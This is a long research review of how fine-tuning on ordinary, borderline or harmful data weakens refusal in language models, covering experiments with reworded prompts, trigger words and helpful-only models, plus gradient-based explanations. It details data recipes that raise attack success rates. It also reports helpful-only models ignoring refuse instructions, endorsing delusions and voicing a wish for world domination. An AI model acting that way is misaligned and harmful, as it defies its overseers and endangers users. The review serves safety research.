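Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as the k-th token, given the prompt and the reply so far, and q(v) is the earlier model's probability. The difference Dₖ was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful reply is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the earlier model would.

The opening words of a reply alone can also produce a refusal. The version of Llama 2 7B without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the prompts. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

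Ordinary training examples open with an answer, so training on them could make such openings more likely for every prompt. The best evidence comes from He and colleagues, who rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. This raised the share of top-scoring harmful replies after training from 13.0% to 55.5%, although the questions were the same. Guo and colleagues tested the reverse by starting replies with a phrase like "I'm sorry". Without any further training, this cut the attack success rate of one damaged Llama model from 59.6% to 2.1%. In another it fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening doesn't fully explain why refusal weakens.

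*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as an established fact about current models, but Qi, Panda and colleagues' token-by-token measurements of fine-tuning come from training on harmful examples. The model is likely to refuse harmful prompts, so it gives the first token of a harmful answer a low probability. If that probability is 0.01, the training loss for the token is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. On an ordinary prompt, the model is already likely to answer, and a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of only about 0.2. Ordinary data should therefore change the probabilities of the opening tokens much less than harmful data does. Harmless prompts that the model initially refuses, the subject of *Safety Offset Learning*, should change them more than prompts it already answers.

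### Does the model forget its safety training?

In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), Alssum, Itani and colleagues attribute the loss of refusal to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a model learned earlier. They adapted several methods designed to prevent forgetting, and these consistently gave a lower attack success rate than standard fine-tuning on three tasks and three families of models. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

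Some methods for preventing forgetting replay earlier examples, and training on examples of refusals should help regardless of what weakened refusal. But it may only partly reverse the loss. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the top harmfulness score fell from 31.8% to around 20%, compared with 5.5% before any fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples worked no better than using 250.

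Fraser and colleagues ran a more direct test by having the Llama 3.2 model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself and then fine-tuning it on its own answers. With the same questions and training procedure, harmful compliance rose only slightly, far less than it did after training on the original answers. The damage therefore came mainly from answers that differed from what the model would have written. This matters for borderline requests because a developer who wants a model to answer what it now refuses has to reward replies that the model wouldn't normally give.

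If the model forgets how to refuse, it doesn't forget very thoroughly. Guo and colleagues brought the ASR back to 0% with only 10 safety examples in a model trained on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 in a model trained on 5,000. They also found that the internal signal for refusal was still present in the damaged model, but the signal for answering had become stronger. This suggests that fine-tuning had mostly broken the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. The repaired models kept most of their scores on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure over-refusal.

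### Does it matter how similar the new data is to the safety data?

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that safeguards break more easily when the new data resembles the safety training data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so they did the safety training themselves, starting from the pretrained Llama 2 7B. For this training, they used either the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, or a random set. The table shows the rate of harmful replies after further training on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with summaries.

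| Later training | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| SAMSum | 5,000 | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| SAMSum | 1,000 | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |

The most similar set did worse than the least similar one every time, but only by 3 to 7 points. In one row, the random set did worst. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 300 prompts, which would give each difference a sampling error of about 4 points, before counting variation between training runs. The largest reduction that Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.33 points, comes from a run that also mixed safety examples into the later training.

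The amount of safety data mattered more. With all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples, the rate after training on Alpaca was 32.3%. A model with no safety training reached 55.3%, so the models with 1,000 safety examples had lost most of the benefit of safety training.

A related idea is that some harmless examples push the model's parameters in directions that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that one published method rated as conflicting least. The attack success rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Conflict makes the damage worse, but most of the damage occurs even with the least conflicting examples.

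Similarity to the safety data has the weakest support of the three explanations. The other two are compatible, because training on answers in an unfamiliar style could change how a model begins its replies, and refusal seems to depend heavily on how they begin.

### What ordinary data can say about borderline requests

These experiments show that training on harmless data can make a model comply with more harmful requests. But the models would have answered most of the training prompts anyway, so the training didn't teach them to answer requests they used to refuse. Learning to answer borderline requests therefore can't have been the main cause of the increase.

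This makes experiments on borderline training harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher trains Llama-3.1-8B on 100 borderline prompts and the ASR rises from 6% to 60%. By itself, that wouldn't show that compliance had spread from borderline requests to harmful ones, because Guo and colleagues got a larger rise from 100 random Alpaca examples. The researcher would also need to train a second model on the same number of ordinary examples with the same settings, and repeat each run several times. Only the difference between the two models' results would be evidence about borderline requests.

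The experiments also resemble a customer adapting a finished model more than a developer preparing a new release. Most used only harmless training data, whereas a developer can include refusals of harmful requests in the same training run.

One result hints that borderline content is riskier to train on than the rest. As a baseline for their own method, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ranked examples by a separate model's safety ratings. In all six combinations of model and dataset, training on the group rated least safe did the most damage. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, the attack success rate (ASR) was 60% after training on that group and between 5% and 15% after training on the others. The ratings may partly reflect style, and we can't tell from them whether the model would have refused any of those prompts before training.

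## What happens when a model is trained to answer requests it used to refuse?

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues trained models to answer harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse. Some of these models then answered most of the harmful requests in a test set, although a safety classifier found nothing harmful in the main training set.

Refusal-to-compliance training rewards a model for answering requests it would otherwise have refused. Fine-tuning on harmful requests with harmful answers does this too, but on different prompts. Wang and colleagues proposed that both kinds of training change the model in the same way, and that a model that learns this change on harmless prompts may apply it to harmful ones. They tested this with LoRA on three small open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B).

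### Trigger words in fixed and random positions

In the simplest experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted words that tend to trigger refusals into ordinary instructions and left the harmless answers unchanged. They inserted one, two or four words at the start of the prompt, at the end, or scattered through it. For a given number of words, they used the same words in all three positions.

They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each version and tested it on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of training prompts that the model refused before training. The second is the attack success rate (ASR) after training, which is the share of AdvBench replies that contain no refusal phrase. Before training, the ASR was about 1%.

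| Position of the words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% / 13% | 81% / 9% | 100% / 17% |
| End | 72% / 9% | 64% / 6% | 94% / 5% |
| Scattered | 33% / 11% | 43% / 32% | 91% / 69% |

The model initially refused 94% of the training prompts when four words were placed at the end of the prompt, and training raised the attack success rate (ASR) to only 5%. When the same four words were scattered through the prompt, the model initially refused slightly fewer (91%), but the ASR reached 69% after training. Across all nine versions, the initial refusal rate hardly predicted the ASR after training (rank correlation 0.10).

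Wang and colleagues conclude that harmful compliance rises only when the training requires a large change in behaviour and the model has no shortcut, meaning a surface feature that lets it produce the right answers without becoming less inclined to refuse in general. When the trigger words always come at the end of the prompt, the model can learn to ignore the end. Scattering the words prevents this shortcut. But a single scattered word produced an initial refusal rate of only 33%, so the model had little to unlearn, and the attack success rate reached only 11%.

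However, the scattered words allow another explanation. The model may have learned to disregard dangerous words wherever they appear. Such words often make a harmful request recognisable, so this habit alone could raise harmful compliance on AdvBench, even if the model stayed just as ready to refuse anything it recognised as harmful. Testing the model on harmful requests without typical trigger words would help separate the two explanations.

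The second condition is also hard to apply to a new dataset, because nobody can yet measure in advance whether the data contains a shortcut. Wang and colleagues considered using how easily a simple classifier could tell the altered prompts from the originals. The classifier could tell them apart in every version of the data, including the scattered ones, so this measure couldn't predict which versions would weaken refusal. Without an independent measure, a researcher could explain any failure to transfer by saying the model must have found a shortcut.

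Each cell in the table comes from one training run, so only the large differences mean much. The smaller Llama model showed a similar pattern during training. Harmful compliance rose early when the words came at the end, then mostly disappeared. When the words were scattered, it also fell somewhat but was still the highest at step 300.

### Rewording the whole request

Inserted words are easy to spot, so Wang and colleagues next reworded entire instructions. They changed ordinary instructions from Alpaca to make each model more likely to refuse, and kept the original answers. One reworded prompt is a request for the main differences between "these two malicious computer programs", and its answer is an ordinary explanation of viruses and worms. The researchers screened both prompts and answers with a safety classifier and discarded the roughly 9% of pairs it flagged. They call the resulting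 dataset SafeOff.

Llama-3.1-8B refused 34.2% of the reworded prompts before training and 1.9% after 300 steps. The table compares the three models' harmfulness scores (from 1 to 5) on the AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench test sets after training on ordinary Alpaca data, on the reworded data and on explicitly harmful data.

| Model | Training data | AdvBench | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
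| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 1.04 | 1.68 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Reworded | 2.56 | 2.53 | 2.72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful | 4.74 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reworded | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful | 4.64 | 3.46 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | Reworded | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful | 4.59 | 3.24 | 3.63 |

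The reworded data had a larger effect than ordinary data in all nine comparisons. Its effect was between 30% and 62% of the way from that of ordinary data to that of harmful data. Two other datasets with mostly harmless content, which earlier researchers had used to weaken refusal, never raised a score above 2.24.

The ordinary and reworded data came from the same source, and the training settings were the same for both, so general damage from fine-tuning can't explain most of the difference. After training on the reworded data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.5% of 200 new ordinary instructions, compared with 3.0% before, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure the quality of its answers.

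A reply can get a high harmfulness score even if it wouldn't help someone do serious harm. The researchers print four replies that their judge model scored 5. One gives a workable plan for ruining a business's reputation with fake reviews and rumours. But the reply to a request for a fake news story that would cause panic is a conventional article about global warming, and the reply to a request for an exam-cheating website lists generic features such as a login page. The scores are therefore better evidence that the models stopped refusing than that they became dangerous.

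### How strongly the model refused at first

To vary only the size of the change, Wang and colleagues reworded each of 100 instructions in four ways, making the model more likely to refuse each version than the last. Before training, they measured how likely the model was to refuse using the refusal loss, the usual fine-tuning loss averaged over the seven tokens of one fixed reply, "I can't fulfill that request." A lower loss means the model is more likely to give that reply. A loss of 1.19 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 4,000 for the whole reply, and a loss of 0.26 to about 1 in 6.

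They then trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on each set of 100 rewordings, always with the same answers, and scored its replies to AdvBench.

| Training prompts | Refusal loss | Refused before training | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest rewording | 1.19 | 6% | 1.07 |
| Second | 0.89 | 18% | 1.62 |
| Third | 0.58 | 49% | 1.72 |
| Strongest rewording | 0.26 | 88% | 2.03 |

The run with the original instructions scored 1.00, so training on these 100 answers had no effect by itself. Harmfulness rose with each increase in initial refusal. But there were only four runs, so this order had a 1 in 24 chance of occurring if the two were unrelated.

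More than half of the increase came between the first two sets, where the share of prompts the model initially refused rose by 12 percentage points. The next 31-point rise in initial refusal added only 0.10 to the score. The share of training prompts that a model refuses is therefore a poor guide to how much harmful compliance will rise. Stronger rewordings may also fit their answers less well, and this experiment can't separate the effect of that poorer fit from the effect of initial refusal.

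### How much of the training data consists of such prompts

A developer would normally mix borderline prompts with many ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues imitated this by training Llama-3.2-3B on sets of 1,000 examples, each with a different share of reworded prompts and the rest ordinary Alpaca examples.

| Share of reworded prompts | ASR | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.33 |
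| 30% | 15% | 1.42 |
| 50% | 15% | 1.40 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.48 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.27 |
| 100% | 94% | 2.47 |

With half of the data reworded, the attack success rate was only 15%. Most of the increase came when more than 70% of the data was reworded, which is far more than a developer would probably use.

A second experiment is less reassuring. The researchers kept all 1,000 reworded examples and added harmless data, either chat summaries from SAMSum or school maths problems from GSM8K. With 1,000 chat summaries added, reworded prompts again made up half of the training set, but the ASR was 86% instead of the earlier 15%. With 2,000 summaries it was 96%. The lowest ASR was 56%, with 2,000 maths problems added.

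The kind of data that fills the rest of the training set seems to matter as well as the share of reworded prompts. If both experiments used the same number of training steps, a model trained on a half-and-half mixture would have seen about 2,000 reworded prompts in either case, counting repeats, so the difference probably doesn't come from how often the models saw them. Ordinary Alpaca instructions closely resemble the reworded prompts, while chat summaries and maths problems are quite different tasks. Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap. Some of it may be chance, since the ASR didn't change steadily as they added more maths problems (86%, 81%, 95%, 56%).

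The harmfulness scores differ less than the ASRs. The half-and-half mixtures scored 1.40 with Alpaca and 1.86 with chat summaries. Many of the extra replies that lacked a refusal phrase therefore gave little help.

### Compliance that appears only with a cue

A standard test could also give a low ASR because its prompts lack a cue from the training data that would make the model comply. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on cues in *Conditional misalignment*, which studies emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip,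 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Training GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat data produced a larger gap. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. With only 20% insecure code, the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python code.

The same could be true of the models that Wang and colleagues trained with trigger words at the end of the prompt. Those models complied with only 5% to 9% of plain harmful requests, but they might comply with many more if an attacker added the trigger words. The models trained on diluted data might also answer harmful requests written in the style of the reworded prompts. Wang and colleagues didn't test either possibility. The comparison is imperfect because Dubiński and colleagues trained on harmful data.

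A cue can work without repeating the exact words of the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models whose training prompts had explicitly asked for or explained an unwanted behaviour, so that the behaviour would mostly disappear without such a prompt. Other prompts could still bring it back, and did so more strongly when the model's internal activations were closer to those for the original training prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than comparisons of the text alone. A developer who tests only the exact trigger words could therefore miss other prompts with the same effect.

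### Comparing the changes to the parameters

If training on reworded prompts teaches the same change as training on harmful data, the two might alter a model's parameters in similar ways. Wang and colleagues checked this on Llama-3.1-8B after 25 steps, using 100 examples of each kind of data. They measured the similarity of two updates, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

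The cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The comparison covered one type of matrix in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

Training on reworded data and training on ordinary data produced fairly similar updates, with a cosine similarity of 0.62. The reworded data was barely closer than the ordinary data to either of two harmful datasets (0.14 against 0.11 for one, and 0.30 against 0.29 for the other).

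The researchers then kept only the 5% of entries in each matrix where the reworded and ordinary updates differed most. On these entries, the reworded update had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with the first harmful dataset, compared with 0.04 for the ordinary update. With the second harmful dataset, the similarity was 0.23 for the reworded update and 0.20 for the ordinary one.

This is weak evidence for a shared change. Picking the entries where two updates differ most tends to make those updates look unrelated, and the remaining differences are small. The cosine between the updates from the two harmful datasets was also only 0.26 over the full matrices, although both datasets train the model to comply with harmful requests. The measure may be too crude to detect a shared change in behaviour.

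### How much this resembles real borderline training

Many of the reworded prompts are unlike the borderline requests that developers care about. One is a request for a review of a recent space disaster film, and another is a question about why decision trees, a standard statistical method, may be better than simpler models. Others lack necessary information, such as the prompt about two malicious programs, which doesn't include their names. A model might reply that it can't fulfil such a request because it is unclear, and learning to answer it anyway would have little to do with harm.

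Gentler rewordings had much weaker effects. Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite the Alpaca instructions in an overly cautious style and trained Llama-3.2-3B on the result. The attack success rate reached 23%, compared with 94% for the main dataset, 16% for plain paraphrases and 4% for the original instructions. The cautious style added only seven percentage points to the effect of paraphrasing. The researchers didn't establish whether the model had rarely refused the cautious prompts before training, or had refused them and then learned a change that didn't transfer to harmful requests.

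Wang and colleagues also tried to check that the answers, rather than the strange prompts, caused the rise in harmful compliance. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same reworded prompts but with refusals as the target replies. The ASR fell to 0%, as they had predicted, but a model trained on a single fixed refusal also refused all 200 ordinary instructions. With 154 different refusals, the model still refused 66.5% of them. A model that refuses almost everything will have a low ASR whatever caused the original rise, so the check failed, and they report the question as unresolved.

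None of their runs included refusals of harmful requests, which a developer would normally keep in the training data. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, came closer to normal practice with the same Llama-3.1-8B model. They generated 3,000 harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals, paired them with helpful answers, and trained the model on these together with TRIDENT-Core, a safety dataset. Refusals fell from 65% to 32% on a test of similar harmless prompts, and rose from 94% to 100% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

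The borderline prompts may still have made the model more likely to comply. On JailbreakV, a jailbreak test, the original model refused 53% of prompts and a model trained on TRIDENT-Core alone refused 81%. Adding the borderline examples reduced this to 74%, or to 66% when the researchers used preference training. Because of the safety data, both rates were still higher than the original model's.

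These models are all small, but in August 2026 OpenAI trained a much larger one, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse fewer dual-use requests about cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals had found that leading models often refused their requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of requests in categories such as bypassing authentication and chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it was built on, completed 2.0% with its external safeguards removed.

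Training a frontier model to answer requests it used to refuse can evidently have a very large effect within the targeted area. The completion rates cover only cybersecurity, so they can't show whether GPT-5.6-Cyber also became more likely to help with weapons or fraud. OpenAI limits access to vetted users, which reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't change what the model learned.

### Training directly on harmful compliance

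Some developers train models to comply with every request, however harmful. They use these helpful-only models to find out, for example, how much a model could help with a cyberattack if it didn't refuse. This kind of fine-tuning should produce the broadest compliance when the model is trained directly on harmful requests.

In 2026, researchers in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes examined several such models in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts, and the Claude Opus 4.5 version did so to some extent. The researchers didn't know how these models had been trained, so they also trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, on maths problems and examples of harmful compliance.

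In a control experiment, the same amount of benign data replaced the harmful examples in supervised fine-tuning. Harmful compliance stayed low, so the examples of compliance caused the rise in harmful compliance. The Qwen models were trained only in English, yet they also complied at high rates with harmful prompts translated into Chinese. They refused fewer questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China, even though the training data didn't cover those topics.

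Other behaviour changed too. Many of the helpful-only models endorsed users' delusions, as if learning not to refuse had also taught them not to disagree. Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, sometimes suggested crimes in reply to harmless questions and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 was misaligned much less often, and when it was, it usually said it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could assist users better. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports a misalignment score of 7% for a helpful-only GPT-4o before any further training. Fine-tuning it on some harmless datasets raised that score as much as threefold.

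These side effects depend partly on how the training is done. The MATS and Anthropic researchers wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only model should behave and why, then added training based on it. The resulting models still complied with harmful requests but were less misaligned, although they often still endorsed delusions. In a comment on the work, another experimenter reported that harmful answers in a neutral style caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic ones.

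Training on harmful compliance is a much stronger intervention than training on borderline requests, so these side effects don't show what a small amount of borderline data would do. They are still a reason to test for similar side effects, not just harmful compliance, after training on borderline requests.

### Is compliance a single disposition?

If a model had one general willingness to comply, training that raised it for some requests should raise it for all requests. Several results fit this idea. Training on answers to reworded questions about films and statistics made models more likely to help with fake news, and training models to comply with harmful requests in English also made them more likely to comply in Chinese.

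The trigger-word experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has a single willingness to comply. Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer prompts that it had refused over 90% of the time, whether the four trigger words were scattered or at the end. That willingness should have risen by about the same amount in both cases, but harmful compliance afterwards differed by a factor of 14.

Helpful-only models also show that a model can stop refusing without changing what it professes to value. After giving a harmful answer, Jinx and the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate when a user asked about it. Most of the helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A model that had only become more obedient would have followed that instruction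 too. The models trained with a constitution were better at refusing when told to, and expressed less regret.

Learning to follow instructions doesn't necessarily make a model comply with harmful requests either. The same researchers used only harmless maths examples to teach instruction-following to models that had no training as assistants. The models then followed instructions on other topics, but some of them often refused harmful requests.

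A model's compliance seems to depend on whether it recognises harm, whether it then refuses, and which instructions it puts first, and training seems able to change each of these separately. Wang and colleagues' data did little to train their models to recognise harm better, because every example rewarded an answer. A model that had stopped refusing altogether would have fitted the data as well as one that had become better at recognising harm.

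## Why would training on one request change the answer to another?

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing them to improve one reply also affects its replies to other prompts. The size of the effect depends on how much the two prompts rely on the same parameters. Ren and Sutherland (2024) analysed this effect in language models in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Lu and colleagues later used their analysis to explain why teaching a model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it refuse harmless ones. The analysis also gives a reason to expect that teaching a model to answer borderline requests makes it answer harmful ones.

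### The effect of one training step

The simplest version of the analysis looks only at the first token of a reply. For a prompt x, the model gives every possible first token v a raw score sᵥ(x) and converts the scores to probabilities:

π(v | x) = exp(sᵥ(x)) / Σ_w exp(s_w(x))

Suppose a developer trains the model on prompt x with a reply that starts with token y. One training step changes the parameters θ by

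Δθ = −η ∇L(x, y)

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient, a list of how fast the training loss rises as each parameter increases. The chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

∇L(x, y) = J(x)ᵀ G(x, y)

Here G(x, y) describes how the loss depends on the scores, and J(x) is a table of how each score depends on each parameter. On a different prompt x′, the scores change by about J(x′)Δθ, which equals −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ G(x, y). The product J(x′) J(x)ᵀ is called K(x′, x). A last factor, A(x′), converts changes in scores to changes in log-probability:

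Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The approximation leaves out terms in η², which are small when the learning rate is small.

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target. Suppose the model starts its reply with "I" (as in "I can't help") 70% of the time and with "Here" 5% of the time, and the training reply starts with "Here". G is then 0.70 for "I" and −0.95 for "Here". Because of the minus sign in the formula, the step lowers the score of "I" and raises the score of "Here". As the model learns the new reply, the gap shrinks, and so do these changes.

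K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, determines how much this push changes the other prompt's scores. It measures how similarly the two prompts' scores depend on the parameters. If the same parameters control the score of "I" on both prompts in similar ways, a step that lowers it on one will lower it on the other. K is close to zero when different parameters control the two scores, so the step barely changes the score on the other prompt.

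A keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. It subtracts from each token's change in score the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, so a token becomes more likely only if its change is above that average.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates K with a model that recognises handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 also made the model more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but hardly changed how it labelled a 0. A 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so in this case the similarities between digits in the model roughly matched those a person would see.

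### A worked example

The formula becomes simpler if the model can only refuse or answer. The log-odds of refusal are the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering. A drops out, because it subtracts the same amount from both log-probabilities. What remains is

change in log-odds on x′ = r × change in log-odds on x

where r is the relative similarity, the similarity between the two prompts divided by the similarity of x to itself. If r stays constant, the same relation holds for the total change over many steps.

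Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt 98% of the time and a borderline one 70% of the time, which are log-odds of refusal of 3.89 and 0.85. Training on the borderline prompt lowers its log-odds by 3, to −2.15, which is a refusal rate of 10%. With a relative similarity of 0.8, the harmful prompt's log-odds fall by 2.4 and its refusal rate drops to 82%. With a relative similarity of 0.3, they fall by 0.9 and the refusal rate is still 95%.

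The table adds a smaller change and a larger one. The harmful prompt starts at 98% each time.

| Borderline refusal, before and after | Fall in log-odds | Harmful refusal, r = 0.8 | Harmful refusal, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 46% | 1 | 96% | 97% |
| 70% to 10% | 3 | 82% | 95% |
| 95% to 11% | 5 | 47% | 92% |

The last two rows end with nearly the same refusal rate on the borderline prompt, but the refusal rate on the harmful prompt falls much further in the last row. A developer who checks only borderline refusals after training would miss this difference. The final rate on the harmful prompt also depends on the rate before training. If the model had initially refused it 80% of the time instead of 98%, a fall of 2.4 in log-odds would have left a refusal rate of only 27%.

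These numbers assume that the training data contains no refusals of harmful prompts. If the developer includes some, each kind of example affects both kinds of prompt. Let a be the total push towards answering that the borderline examples exert on borderline prompts, and b the total push towards refusing that the harmful examples exert on harmful prompts. If r is the same in both directions, then

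change on borderline prompts = −a + r b

change on harmful prompts = −r a + b

Suppose the developer wants to lower the borderline log-odds by 3 and leave the harmful log-odds unchanged. This requires b = r a and a = 3 / (1 − r²). Raising the relative similarity r from 0.3 to 0.8 increases b from about 1.0 to about 6.7. Higher similarity therefore makes the two goals harder to combine, but they are incompatible only when the similarity is exactly 1.

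### How similar are harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts?

Lu and colleagues estimated K while they trained a model to refuse toxic prompts. They used 25 toxic and 25 pseudo-harmful prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and divided each value by a prompt's similarity to itself. The average similarity between toxic and pseudo-harmful prompts was high throughout training and changed little, even as the model learned to refuse.

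They also followed individual prompts during training. One was about how to terminate people the user doesn't like, and another was about how to eliminate jobs at the user's company. In all three models they trained, the probabilities of refusing these two prompts rose and fell together. The formula predicts this for similar prompts, though two prompts are only an illustration.

The estimate of K is rough and based on few prompts. The full table of gradients for a model with billions of parameters doesn't fit in memory, so Lu and colleagues used only the highest-scoring tokens and a subset of the parameters, such as those in the last few layers. They also summarised K by its overall size, which is never negative. A large value shows that training on one prompt strongly affects the other, but not whether refusal becomes more or less likely.

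The choice of prompts may have raised the similarity. XSTest's unsafe prompts are small edits of its safe ones, so the two kinds share much of their wording. Harmful prompts from another source might be less similar to the pseudo-harmful ones. Lu and colleagues also found that ordinary prompts were more similar to pseudo-harmful prompts than to one another. They attribute this to flaws in pretraining, but style could also help explain it, since Alpaca's instructions cover many kinds of task and two of them may have little in common.

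Finally, the measurement covers only the first token of each reply. Lu and colleagues justify this by citing research that found the first token largely determines whether a model refuses, but Guo and colleagues found that the opening of a reply doesn't always determine this.

### Would compliance spread in the other direction?

Lu and colleagues measured how refusal spreads from toxic prompts to pseudo-harmful ones. One can infer from the formula that compliance also spreads from pseudo-harmful prompts to harmful ones, but they didn't test this.

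The inference relies on a symmetry. Take a harmful prompt x′ with a refusal y′, and a borderline prompt x with an answer y. After one small step of training on the borderline pair, the log-probability of the refusal changes by about

η ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)

Swapping the two pairs gives the same number, so if training on the refusal makes the borderline answer less likely, training on the borderline answer makes the refusal less likely by the same amount in log-probability. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves this symmetry for a single training step. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) describes it for models whose outputs change almost linearly with their parameters.

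The symmetry holds only if both steps start from the same parameters. In practice, a developer first trains the model to refuse and later trains it to answer borderline requests. The similarity may be much the same by then, as Lu and colleagues' measurements suggest, but the gaps and probabilities have changed. Ren found that, for this reason, the effects between pairs of digits weren't strictly symmetric.

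Refusals also tend to start with the same few words, while answers start in many different ways. When a model tends to refuse, G is positive for the usual opening of a refusal, whatever the training answer says. Each such borderline example therefore pushes that opening down, and these effects add up even if the examples push different answers up. Wang and colleagues likewise attribute their results to the direction of the change, not to the content of the reworded prompts.

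### Refusal examples push in a few shared directions

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared gradients computed over whole replies, so their analysis doesn't depend on the first token alone. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the gradients from harmful prompts paired with refusals were very similar to each other. The gradients from ordinary prompts paired with answers varied more, as did those from pseudo-harmful prompts paired with answers. When many examples have similar gradients, their effects add up during training instead of partly cancelling out.

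To measure this concentration, the researchers found the directions in parameter space that account for most of the gradients' squared length. The share that the top k directions account for is

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

where σⱼ is the strength of the gradients in direction j and r is the total number of directions. If 200 gradients spread evenly over 200 directions, the top 10 would account for only 5%.

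Refusals share much of their wording, which could by itself make their gradients similar. The researchers therefore paired harmless prompts with the same 200 refusals, to separate the effect of the wording from that of harmful prompts. They also subtracted each group's average gradient to remove the part shared by every example. The table shows the share in the top 10 directions, averaged over five runs.

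| Prompts | Replies | All of the gradient | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless | The same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless | Helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

On harmless prompts, replacing helpful answers with refusals raised the share from 29% to 57%, so shared wording explains much of the concentration. Switching to harmful prompts raised it further, to 78%. With the average subtracted, refusals add only 8 percentage points, and harmful prompts add another 27.

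The control doesn't show that harmfulness itself causes the rest. Harmful test prompts often resemble each other in style, which could make their gradients similar whatever the reply. A fourth group that paired harmful prompts with compliant answers would have tested this. The researchers also paired the refusals with harmless prompts at random, so a refusal might mention a topic that its prompt never raised. Such mismatches could have made the gradients for those pairs more varied.

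Chen and colleagues use this concentration to explain over-refusal as a shift in the refusal boundary, which separates the prompts a model refuses from those it answers. In classifiers, an imbalance between the training signals for two classes can move the boundary towards one of them. Here, the signals from refusing harmful prompts are concentrated in a few directions, while those from answering pseudo-harmful prompts are less consistent. The boundary then moves so that the model refuses some harmless prompts, even when its training data includes correct answers to such prompts.

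To make this precise, they define a margin m as the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. After one step on the harmful examples, the margin on a pseudo-harmful prompt changes by about

Δm ≈ η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harmful

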